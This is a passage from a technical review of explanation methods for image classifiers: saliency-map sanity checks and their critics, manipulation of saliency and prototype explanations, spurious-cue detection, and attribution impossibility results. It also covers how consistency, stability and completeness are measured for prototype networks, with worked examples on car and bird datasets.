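Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map and a map from an untrained network may both mark it. They therefore designed tasks for which they knew which part of the image a correct map should mark. In one, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop passes the sanity check on these tasks. In their examples, both it and the plain gradient marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for an untrained one.

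A cropped photograph from Stanford Cars shows little besides one car, so a saliency map that highlights the car is weak evidence that training affected the map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with the test itself. One is that noisy maps get better scores. SSIM contains a term for how strongly two maps vary together, and this term is close to zero for two unrelated patterns of random dots. A method that draws only random dots would therefore get an excellent score. This favours plain gradients, which are noisy.

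The other problem is that scrambling the last layers leaves part of the network intact. If the early layers hardly respond to a smooth lake, no later layer can make the lake important, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after the scrambling. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

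They also compared the randomisation test with a second test, in which they blurred the image regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much confidence the network lost. Across three networks, Guided Backprop did substantially better on this second test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both when the weights were scrambled. The randomisation test alone is therefore not a reliable way to rank the methods.

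None of these critics rejects the underlying idea. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map can't explain a network it doesn't depend on, but they suspect that nearly all methods would pass a careful version of the test. Hedström et al. (2023) propose two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents them again. One reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The other avoids similarity measures such as SSIM by scrambling the whole network and measuring how much more complex the map becomes. The test remains in use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers report at least one of the two original checks together with measures of faithfulness and stability. It adds that strong claims about a network's reasoning shouldn't rest solely on a method that largely ignores the network's weights.

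#### The same test on a prototype panel

According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, the weight test can apply to any type of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure. For a ProtoPNet panel, the design partly determines the result. Scrambling the last layer would make the answers arbitrary but change only the weights, contributions and class totals in the panel. Every activation map and prototype image would stay the same, because the network computes the similarities before that layer. Scrambling the backbone would change the similarity scores. But if the developers then projected the prototypes again, each one would still get a crop from a photograph of its own class, so a panel for the 2012 Audi would show pieces of 2012 Audis even though the network had lost everything it had learned.

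If the labels were scrambled, the photographs filed under "Audi S4 sedan, 2012" would include vans, coupés and pickups, and so would the prototype images. Adding these images therefore makes scrambled labels easy to spot but does little to reveal meaningless weights.

### Changing the map without changing the answer

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that an algorithm can add a barely visible pattern to a photograph that turns its saliency map into any picture an attacker chooses, while the network's output stays the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an earlier experiment on the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a related method, in which slightly altered photographs kept their predicted labels but their maps shifted to features that a person would not consider important.

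The function sin(100x)/100 shows how a tiny change in input can reverse the gradient without changing the output. Its value stays between −0.01 and 0.01. At x = 0, the value is 0 and the slope is 1. At x = 0.0314, the value is again 0, but the slope is −1. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* derives a limit on how much the gradient can change between two images. The limit grows with the curvature of the network's output and the distance between the images, so a network with less curvature would leave an attacker less room to change the gradient.

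The altered map may be correct, since the gradient at the altered photograph may really differ. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such a pattern by chance. The experiments suggest that a gradient describes only a very small neighbourhood around a photograph, and they are weaker evidence that maps of normal photographs are false. They matter most when someone has a motive to deceive, such as a company that wants to hide which features its classifier uses.

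This limit largely applies to prototype images too. An attacker who wants to keep the class total unchanged can't change the similarity scores freely. But the total doesn't depend on where the best match is, so the attacker could move the coloured region from the grille to the road. The pictures themselves aren't safe either, since Baniecki and Biecek showed that prototype explanations can also be manipulated.

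### Irrelevant cues that the map doesn't reveal

People often use saliency maps to check whether a network relies on something it should ignore, such as a dealer's watermark in the corner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use on networks they had deliberately made faulty. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same cue to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the affected class, and as normal if the figure was below 10%.

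One of their tasks was to tell dog breeds apart, which is closer to the car task than their work with hand and knee X-rays is. The table gives average SSIM values for the text tag. They treat values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

| Comparison on dog photographs | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tag present: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
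| Normal network, tag present: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tag absent: maps of the two networks against each other | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the maps of the faulty network mark the tag, but the maps of the normal network mark it almost as clearly, and slightly more clearly with the plain gradient. A developer who saw the tag marked would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. The gap was larger on the hand X-rays, at 0.65 against 0.56 for the plain gradient. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no obvious object for a map to mark.

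The last row covers a developer who doesn't know about the tag and only has photographs without it. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps are only weakly similar. This difference doesn't necessarily alert the developer to a problem, because two noisy maps can differ in many ways unrelated to the tag. In a study with 200 people, participants who hadn't heard about the possible cues did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any type of explanation.

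Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that saliency maps often contain evidence that a network relies on a spurious cue, but that people can't see it. For each of three cues in toy images of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise the faulty networks from their explanations. With saliency maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on networks it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. On images from the affected class that didn't contain the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

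This counters the claim that the maps contain no useful information, but it has limited practical use. The classifier learned from 140 networks with known labels for each cue, so someone had already decided which cue to look for. A developer who has one car classifier and doesn't suspect any particular cue has no such training set.

Both studies also tested explanations that list the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Of the explanations tested, these are the most similar to prototype images. Cardozo and colleagues found the lists more informative than saliency maps, and 80% to 89% of the networks were identified correctly with them. Adebayo and colleagues found that more of the images at the top of the list contained the cue when the network was faulty. But they warn that such a list can give false confidence, and that the developer must already know the cue and choose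 a test image that contains it.

Prototype images probably help viewers notice a cue they didn't already suspect when the cue is visible and local. If several crops for one model year contain the same watermark, for example, a viewer can spot it without looking for it. A blurred background or a typical level of image noise would look unremarkable in any crop, so prototypes would not help viewers notice cues of this kind.

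### What attribution scores can't settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on attribution methods, which give each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its share in the output. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for one or more chosen baseline inputs, such as a black image. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

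A model whose input is a single pixel shows the difficulty. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and the baseline is 0. Two networks both output 0.8 for this pixel and 0.3 for the baseline, so a complete method must give the pixel 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in both. But around 0.6, one network's output rises with brightness and the other's falls, so a user can't tell from the 0.5 whether slightly brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output. Conversely, two networks that behave identically near 0.6 get different numbers if their outputs for the baseline differ.

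The general proof follows the same plan. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a network that has both. Suppose a user then tries to decide between two possible behaviours from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting one behaviour, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly recognising the other. Their sum can't exceed 1, which is what the user would get by tossing a coin.

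The theorem requires that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models is rich enough to include the constructed networks. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The theorem describes the worst case, and training may never produce such networks. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result: for a family of very simple one-variable functions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

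They also tested saliency maps on networks trained on three sets of small images. The maps were used to predict whether brightening a single pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were no better, although the theorem doesn't cover them and the plain gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes. This is a harsh test, because people normally look at whole regions of a map. The theorem does extend to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't measure how maps perform on a region the size of a grille. The experiments also don't include Grad-CAM.

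Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example, a user who wants to know whether ten watermark pixels matter assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and looks for an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by up to 5%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five runs, so the number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of pixels.

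A prototype network avoids the limit in its last step, which is linear in the similarity scores, so each contribution has a definite meaning. If a prototype has a weight of 1.18, lowering its similarity score by 1 lowers the class score by 1.18, as long as the other similarity scores stay the same. The limit still applies to the computation from the pixels to the similarity scores, which uses the same kind of backbone as any other classifier. To find out whether the shape of the Audi's grille produced the match, someone has to change the shape in the photograph and recompute the score.

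## Whether the model's similarity matches what people see

A viewer compares the prototype image with the marked region of the new photograph by eye. This comparison explains the network's score only if two patches are close in the feature space exactly when they look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if this condition holds. The condition fails if the network gives a high score to patches that look nothing alike, or a low score to patches that a person can hardly tell apart.

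They argue that pointing out a resemblance tells someone else your reason only if you both find things similar for the same reasons. This requires more than agreement about which things are similar, because a viewer and the network may both match two tail lamps but for different reasons.

### Matches that a person would not see

ProtoViT's match between a bird's eye and a headlamp came from a network that researchers had altered on purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues left the network alone and altered the photographs. They trained ProtoPNets on birds in the usual way and chose a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on a bird's head. An algorithm then searched for a pattern of noise that would move the match to another place, by maximising

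(average similarity at the new positions) − (average similarity at the original positions)

The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to see, and it affected only the two regions involved. In one example, the best match for the head prototype moved from the head to the belly, with a higher score than before. The network still classified the species correctly. A panel for that photograph would show a picture of a head beside a box around the belly.

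Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this works on 200 correctly classified photographs by trying to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. With a ResNet-18 backbone, at least one prototype moved in 99.5% of the photographs, compared with 93.0% for a ResNet-34. The rate for any one prototype may be lower, since each photograph allowed five attempts.

They also tried adversarial training, a standard defence that adds this kind of noise to the training photographs. The success rates dropped to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34. Few developers would accept a loss of about 20 points for better explanations.

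The experiment shows that the similarity score can depend on details that nobody can see. As with the attacks on saliency maps, such noise is unlikely to occur by chance, so the result isn't evidence that panels for normal photographs often contain absurd matches.

### Differences that a person would not notice

A second experiment used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, and leaves faint marks that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed all their photographs, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed images. A developer who collects photographs from several sources could create a similar mixture by accident.

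They then took compressed test photographs of the affected species and noted the highest-scoring prototype for each. In the published examples, these prototypes scored much lower on the uncompressed originals, although the two versions look almost the same. Different prototypes now scored highest, so a panel would have shown different pictures.

The table gives the accuracy of these networks, of networks trained in the usual way, and of networks trained with a remedy described below.

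| Backbone | Usual training, original photographs | Half the species compressed in training and test | Half compressed in training, original photographs in test | Random compression in training, original photographs in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Compressing the training photographs of half the species raised accuracy when the test photographs of those species were compressed too, probably because the network could use the compression marks to tell which half a bird belonged to. When the test photographs were not compressed, accuracy fell sharply. If the network still recognised about 80% of the birds in the uncompressed half, it recognised only about 10% to 20% in the other half.

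The explanation doesn't show this. A viewer who saw two birds' heads side by side with a high similarity score would attribute the score to the plumage, when much of it came from compression marks. The same could happen with cars. If most pictures of one car model came from a single dealer's website, a prototype could encode that site's compression while its picture showed an ordinary grille.

The remedy was to compress each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. The scores then changed much less between the two versions of a photograph, though the problem didn't disappear. Accuracy on original photographs stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy with usual training. This method takes far less computation than adversarial training, but it works only against differences the developer has thought of.

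Schlinge and colleagues tested milder changes on several datasets, including cars. They slightly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, added a little noise, blur and JPEG compression, and followed the five highest-scoring prototypes of each photograph. PIP-Net's matches kept their places and scores better than ProtoPNet's and ProtoPool's. PIP-Net's training encourages this, because the model processes two altered versions of each photograph and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. The test made all the changes at once, so the effect of each one on the matches is unknown.

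### Which visual property produces a match

The written explanations that Nauta and colleagues add to prototype images come from changing one property at a time. Their program makes five altered versions of a photograph:

- for hue, it shifts the colours, so that a blue bird may turn purple
- for saturation, it blends the photograph with a greyscale copy
- for contrast, it blends the photograph with a uniform grey
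- for shape, it displaces the pixels along a wave
- for texture, it smooths away fine detail

A drastic colour change would lower the score more than a slight shape change, even if the network relied more on shape. Nauta and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of the five changes so that each moved the latent patches by the same average distance.

The importance of a property for one match is the original similarity score minus the score after the change, both at the same grid position. If a score of 4.0 falls to 2.5 when the hue changes and to 3.8 when the shape changes, hue has an importance of 1.5 and shape 0.2. To describe a prototype in general, they average over all training images:

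general importance = Σ (gₖ × importance in image k) / Σ gₖ

Here gₖ is the original score of image k. The weighting is necessary because an image that doesn't contain the prototype's feature has a low score, which can't drop much. Suppose hue has an importance of 1.5 in an image that scores 4.0 and 0.1 in an image that scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.8, but the weighted average is 1.34, closer to the 1.5 for the image that contains the feature.

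Researchers applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes. One prototype image shows red webbed feet. Hue mattered most for this prototype and shape very little, and the highest-scoring photographs of other species showed red feet without webs, though a viewer might expect matches with other webbed feet. Another prototype image shows a red eye, but hue had little importance, and the prototype also matched a bird with a black eye. The matching birds shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

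Prototypes that look alike can also represent different visual features. Of four very similar prototypes of the white pelican, one depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Even a single prototype matched different photographs for different reasons, so its general importance values are only a rough guide to a particular match.

Nobody knows the true reasons for the matches, so Nauta and colleagues couldn't check the values directly. They compared the values from the training and test images and concluded that the two sets did not differ, but they support this with very small p-values, which in the test they used would normally indicate a difference. The high-scoring photographs are better evidence. The changes also overlap, since smoothing texture can blur an outline. A high value for shape doesn't show which shape.

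### Paint colour on cars

Paint colour is almost useless for identifying a car's model year, but it fills most of the picture in a crop of a door. Viewers may therefore think the model matched two red doors by colour, or reject a match between a red door and a blue one that is based on the shape of the handle. Nauta and colleagues' hue test could show whether the model relied on colour in such cases, but they ran it only on birds.

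*LucidPPN* builds the separation into the network. One branch processes a greyscale copy of the photograph and so responds to shape and texture. The other shrinks the photograph to a grid of 28 by 28 coloured pixels and processes each pixel by itself, so it can respond to colour but not to shape. At each position, the network multiplies the two similarities, which both lie between 0 and 1:

combined similarity = shape and texture similarity × colour similarity

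A headlamp with a value of 0.9 for shape and texture and 0.5 for colour gets a combined value of 0.45, and the panel can show that colour lowered the score. The network takes the highest combined value for each prototype and averages these values over the prototypes of a class. During training, a separate program divides each object into parts, so that the same prototype number refers to the same part in every class. This makes the explanations for two car models easier to compare.

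On Stanford Cars, the greyscale branch alone reached 91.7% accuracy, and adding colour did not change this. Adding colour raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8% on birds and from 93.6% to 95.3% on flowers. A network evidently doesn't need colour to recognise cars, but an ordinary network may use it anyway.

In the paper's tests on birds, randomly changing the hues of the test photographs while preserving their brightness reduced PIP-Net's accuracy from 83.9% to 53.0%. *LucidPPN*'s accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, and its greyscale branch stayed at 80.3%. PIP-Net therefore relied on colour far more than the task required. With so few training photographs per car model, a network could learn to associate a car model with silver if most photographs of that model happen to show silver cars.

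Converting an image to greyscale doesn't remove all information about paint colour. The conversion computes brightness as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, so on a scale from 0 to 1, pure red becomes 0.299, pure blue 0.114 and white 1. A white car and a black one therefore still give the greyscale branch very different inputs. The branch also combines shape with texture, which the paper lists as a limitation.

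The separation seems to help people a little. In a study with 60 participants and bird photographs, those who saw *LucidPPN* explanations were right 67.9% of the time about which of two species the network had chosen, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net and 50% for guessing. The difference between the two networks is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

### Whether a prototype stays on the same part

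If a prototype stands for a headlamp, its best match should be on a headlamp in every photograph that shows one. The HIVE study, which tested explanations on people, asked participants to rate how similar the matched regions looked. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) wanted measures that don't need human judges, so they used the bird dataset's part labels, which give the positions of 15 parts such as the beak, the throat and the left wing.

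They enlarge the activation map and place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around its highest point. For each part i, they then count over the test photographs of the prototype's class:

aᵢ = (photographs with part i inside the box) / (photographs in which part i is visible)

A prototype counts as consistent if aᵢ is at least 0.8 for some part, and the network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent. Dividing by only the photographs that show the part would matter especially for cars. Suppose tail lamps are visible in 20 of 40 photographs and the prototype matches them in all 20. Then aᵢ is 1, but dividing by all 40 would give 0.5, and the prototype would fall short of the 0.8 threshold.

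The stability score measures whether the box still contains the same parts after the program adds random noise to the photograph:

stability = average over prototypes of the share of photographs in which the parts inside the box stay the same

The box covers about a tenth of the photograph, so on a bird's head it may contain the beak, the forehead and an eye together. A prototype can therefore be consistent without singling out one of them. Consistency also doesn't show why the match occurs, since a prototype could match the head every time because of compression marks or hue.

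ProtoPNet did poorly on this test. With five backbones, only 15.1% to 31.6% of its prototypes were consistent. Huang and colleagues found similarly low values, 10.6% to 27.3%, on PartImageNet, a dataset with part labels for 158 categories, so the problem isn't limited to birds.

They attribute part of it to prototypes influencing the scores of other classes. A wing prototype of the chipping sparrow has to match that bird's wing but not the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. The same conflict arises with a door that looks alike on both Audis. In their own network, which later papers call EvalProtoPNet, a prototype affects only the score of its own class. With a ResNet-34 backbone, this raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%. Adding a loss term that keeps the layout of the late features close to that of earlier layers raised it to 70.6%.

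#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhu and colleagues measured both scores in 2025 for networks with a DINOv2 backbone and five prototypes per class. Carretero and colleagues published a comparison of networks with convolutional backbones in 2026. All the figures are for birds.

| Network | Backbone | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | convolutional | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| ProtoPool | convolutional | 35.7% | 58.4% |
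| PIP-Net | convolutional | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| OPAL | convolutional | 50.5% | 75.9% |
| LucidPPN | convolutional | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| ProtoPNet | DINOv2 | 1.3% | 63.8% |
| ProtoPool | DINOv2 | 29.3% | 57.5% |
| TesNet | DINOv2 | 58.6% | 74.6% |
| EvalProtoPNet | DINOv2 | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Zhu's network | DINOv2 | 66.4% | 83.0% |

The newer networks are clearly better than ProtoPNet, but even in the best of them more than a quarter of the prototypes fail the consistency test. *LucidPPN* probably leads because a program divides the birds into parts during training. Different backbones may explain some of the gap between the older and newer convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues measured ProtoPNet and ProtoPool with a ResNet-152, while OPAL uses the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny.

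ProtoPNet with DINOv2 has almost no consistent prototypes but a stability of 63.8%. The stability formula may explain this, since a box that contains no labelled part before or after the noise counts as unchanged, and a prototype that stays on the background therefore gets a perfect score. In the examples Zhu and colleagues show, this network's activation is mostly outside the bird. A high stability score is therefore a good sign only if consistency is also high.

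These results also weaken Huang and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks generally score higher on both measures. ProtoPNet with DINOv2 is highly accurate, but its consistency is only 1.3%. In OPAL, removing the competition between prototypes and the rule that only the best match counts lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and consistency by 10.2 points.

#### Why there are no such figures for cars

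Stanford Cars has no part labels, so Huang and colleagues report only accuracy for cars, and Carretero and colleagues also report both scores only for birds. The annotators who marked car parts by hand labelled 15% of the images, or about 12 photographs per car model, while the bird dataset has about 30 labelled test photographs per species. With so few car photographs, one or two misses could decide whether a prototype reaches the 0.8 threshold.

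Stability is easier to measure. In one variant, Huang and colleagues ignore the parts and check whether the boxes before and after the noise share at least 80% of the total area they cover. On birds with a ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's stability was 53.8% by the original measure and 35.1% by this one, while EvalProtoPNet's was 72.1% and 70.4%. This variant needs only the photographs and the network, so researchers could already use it on cars.

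## How much of the decision the top prototypes account for

A ProtoPNet for cars computes 1,960 similarity scores for every photograph, and a panel can show only a few of them. Even a strong match usually adds only a modest share of the total. The match on the woodpecker's head supplies 23% of the points for its species, and the largest contribution on the Acura's sheet is 13%. The designers' choice of which prototypes to show, and how much the hidden ones could matter, therefore affect what a viewer learns about the decision.

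### Three ways to choose the prototypes

A panel can list the prototypes with the highest similarity scores in the whole network, those with the highest contributions to the predicted class, or those with the highest similarity scores among the predicted class's own prototypes. Each rule can put a different prototype at the top. Suppose four prototypes respond to a photograph of the 2012 Audi, with these invented numbers:

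| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for its own class | Contribution to 2012 | Contribution to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, 2007 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Door, 2012 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Grille, 2012 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.95 | 0 |
| Grille, 2007 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 9.75 | 6.5 |

The 2007 car's door has the highest similarity score overall but adds nothing to the total for 2012. Among the prototypes of the predicted class, 2012, the door has the highest score and the grille makes the largest contribution. When the weights are nearly equal, as on the Acura's sheet, ranking the class's own prototypes by score or by contribution gives almost the same list. The two lists can differ more in PIP-Net, where classes share prototypes and weight them differently.

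Chen and colleagues use more than one rule to choose which prototypes to show. Their woodpecker panel goes class by class, but another figure shows the three prototypes closest to a photograph, whatever their class. For a Florida jay, all three are jay wings, and for a cardinal, all three are cardinal heads. The species are right, but a list chosen this way may show only one part of the bird.

On Stanford Cars, Schlinge and colleagues compared the prototypes that reached the top five for photographs of the same car model. In ProtoPNet, the average cosine distance between these prototypes rounded to 0.00, so their vectors pointed in almost the same direction. This fits other evidence that a class's prototypes often duplicate one another, although their scores can still differ.

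The ranking by score is also unstable. When Schlinge and colleagues slightly altered the photographs, ProtoPNet's top five prototypes moved an average of 9.8 places among the 1,960. That average may include a few very large jumps, but any prototype that drops five places leaves the top five. The predicted car model moved only 0.6 places in the ranking of classes, so the top prototypes changed more readily than the prediction. In PIP-Net, the top five prototypes moved an average of 0.8 places.

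One reason may be that so many prototypes respond at once. In ProtoPNet, an average of 1,198 prototypes scored more than a tenth of the highest score, compared with 69 in PIP-Net. Most of them have almost no effect on the predicted class, because over 99% of the weights in ProtoPNet's last layer were close to zero. The remaining weights average about 13 per car model. The total for each car model is therefore a fairly short sum, but the prediction depends on comparing all 196 totals.

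In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) count only the prototypes that score above 0.1 and have a weight for at least one class. By this count, their network uses about nine prototypes for a photograph of a car, four of them for the predicted class. They list 1,960 for ProtoPNet, but that figure includes prototypes with very low scores, so the comparison overstates the difference.

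### Why this car rather than that one

In the table, the 2012 Audi scores 3.25 points higher than the 2007 one. The grille prototypes contribute 4.95 − 1.5 = 3.45 points to this difference, and the door prototypes contribute 4.8 − 5.0 = −0.2. The grille accounts for more than the whole difference because the door slightly favours the wrong car.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, says that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that they often leave the alternative, called the foil, unspoken. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name a cause of P and point out that nothing corresponding happened in the case of Q. A complete account of why a barn burned down would include the oxygen in the air, but people rarely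 want to know about that. The Audi's door is like the oxygen because it adds to both totals.

By Lipton's rule, the explanation for the Audi is that its grille closely matches a 2012 prototype and doesn't closely match any 2007 prototype. An ordinary panel shows only the first part. The second part depends on a low score, the 1.5 for the 2007 grille, which a list of top prototypes would leave out. To show both parts, a panel has to include prototypes of the runner-up, including some that match badly. The viewer would also have to pair up the two cars' prototypes, because nothing in ProtoPNet links one car's grille prototype to another's, and the runner-up may not have a grille prototype at all.

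In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to saliency maps. They compute the gradient of a loss that measures how far the network is from answering Q instead of P, and use it in Grad-CAM in place of the usual gradient. If the network is almost certain of P, this is nearly the same as taking the gradient of P's class score minus Q's. For a Stanford Cars photograph of a Bugatti Veyron, the map marks the roof when the comparison is between a convertible and a coupé, and the sloping bonnet when the alternative is an Audi or a Volvo with a boxy bonnet. These examples are plausible, but they don't test whether the roof or the bonnet decided the answer.

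How informative a comparison is depends on the foil. Prabhushankar and colleagues point out that for a photograph of a bull mastiff, most of the 999 possible alternatives in ImageNet give the same map, which marks the dog's face whether the alternative is a golf ball or a minibus. Only a similar class, such as the boxer, narrows the map to the snout. Comparing the 2012 Audi with a minivan would be as uninformative as comparing the dog with a golf ball. The network's runner-up is a sensible default, but a user who expected a different car would need that car's prototypes instead.

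### When the displayed scores guarantee the answer

Comparing the predicted class with the runner-up covers only one alternative. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that the displayed scores should be enough to rule out every other class. They define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about a photograph's feature vectors or similarity scores such that every image with the same facts gets the same class. Earlier work looked for sets of pixels with this property, but finding them in a large network takes a great deal of computation, and scattered pixels mean little to a person.

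Their invented example is a network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. In one photograph, the best match is the royal penguin's beak, which scores 8, and the network chooses royal penguin by 115 points to 47. In another photograph, the beak also scores 8, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7, up from 1 and 3 in the first, and the network chooses emperor penguin by 137 to 115. A panel with only the top prototype would show the same beak and the same score for both photographs.

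A list of the top prototypes also carries some information about the hidden ones, since none of them can score higher than the lowest on the list. The top-k procedure of Soria and colleagues uses this to find out how long the list must be:

1. Sort the prototypes by similarity score and put the highest one on the list.
2. Treat the scores on the list as exact, and allow every other score to be anything from 0 to the lowest score on the list.
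3. For each rival class, choose the allowed scores that help it most. A hidden prototype gets the maximum if its weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and 0 if it is smaller.
4. Rule out the rival if the predicted class still has at least as many points.
5. If any rival is left, add the next prototype to the list and repeat from step 2.

In the earlier example with cars A and B, A's grille scored 3.04, A's headlamp 1.79 and B's grille 1.47, and the other three prototypes scored less. The actual totals were 5.53 for A and 3.08 for B. The procedure runs as follows:

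| Prototypes on the list | Lowest possible total for A | Highest possible total for B | Is A certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's grille | 3.04 | 9.13 | no |
| A's grille and headlamp | 4.83 | 5.37 | no |
| A's grille and headlamp, B's grille | 4.83 | 4.40 | yes |

The first two prototypes on the list give A at least 3.04 + 1.79 = 4.83 points. B could still score higher, because each of its three prototypes could score as much as A's headlamp, for a total of 3 × 1.79 = 5.37. The third prototype on the list belongs to B and scores 1.47, so B can have at most 3 × 1.47 = 4.41 points, which is less than A's 4.83.

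When the owner fitted B's wheels, the network classified the car as B because the wheel prototype scored 6.81. The prototypes with the next two scores, 3.04 and 1.79, are evidence for A, but the procedure must include them to guarantee the answer B. A's highest possible total, 6.62, is below the 6.81 that B is sure to have only when all three prototypes are included.

A list restricted to the predicted class doesn't provide this kind of guarantee, because it omits other classes' scores even when they are higher than those shown. In the example, each of the rival's three prototypes could then score up to the maximum of 9.21.

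Suppose the ten highest-scoring prototypes all belong to the predicted class, and every prototype has the same weight for its own class. Those ten are then enough to show that no other class has a higher total, because each of another class's ten prototypes scores no more than the lowest of them. A viewer can check this at a glance if the panel ranks prototypes by score and names the class of each.

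### How many prototypes the car network needed

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The network for Stanford Cars was 90% accurate. It needed an average of 24.9 prototypes to guarantee its answer, 12.3 when the answer was right and 140.6 when it was wrong. The average number needed was higher than the ten usually shown in an explanation on every dataset except one of handwritten digits, so they conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations for their networks are "misleading, or optimistic".

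For cars, the averages don't support such a strong conclusion. Wrong answers came from about a tenth of the photographs but contributed more than half of the overall average. Correct answers needed 12.3 prototypes on average, which is only slightly more than ten, and the average doesn't show how many photographs needed more than ten. A list of ten would determine 90% of the answers if 90 out of 100 photographs needed 8 prototypes and the other 10 needed 51, but none of them if every photograph needed 12 or 13, and the average could be 12.3 in both cases. The evidence is stronger for birds, where even the correct answers needed 217 prototypes on average.

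The difference between right and wrong answers is large, probably because several car models have similar scores when the network makes a mistake. The list must then include many prototypes before it rules out all of these models. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the list as a warning that the network's answer is uncertain. A small gap between the two highest class totals gives a similar warning and needs no extra computation. The longest lists are useless as explanations, since nobody will study 140 pairs of pictures to understand one answer. Soria and colleagues accept that such explanations are too large for people, and treat this as a finding about the networks.

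#### Using the distances between prototypes

The top-k procedure ignores where the prototypes lie in the feature space, although their positions limit which scores can occur together. If a latent patch is 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 1 from a second one, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the second. The viewer can then know that the patch's similarity score for the second prototype is between 0.60 and 0.80 without seeing the score. Soria and colleagues also tried bounding scores this way, along with a refinement that combines several distances to confine the patch to a small sphere.

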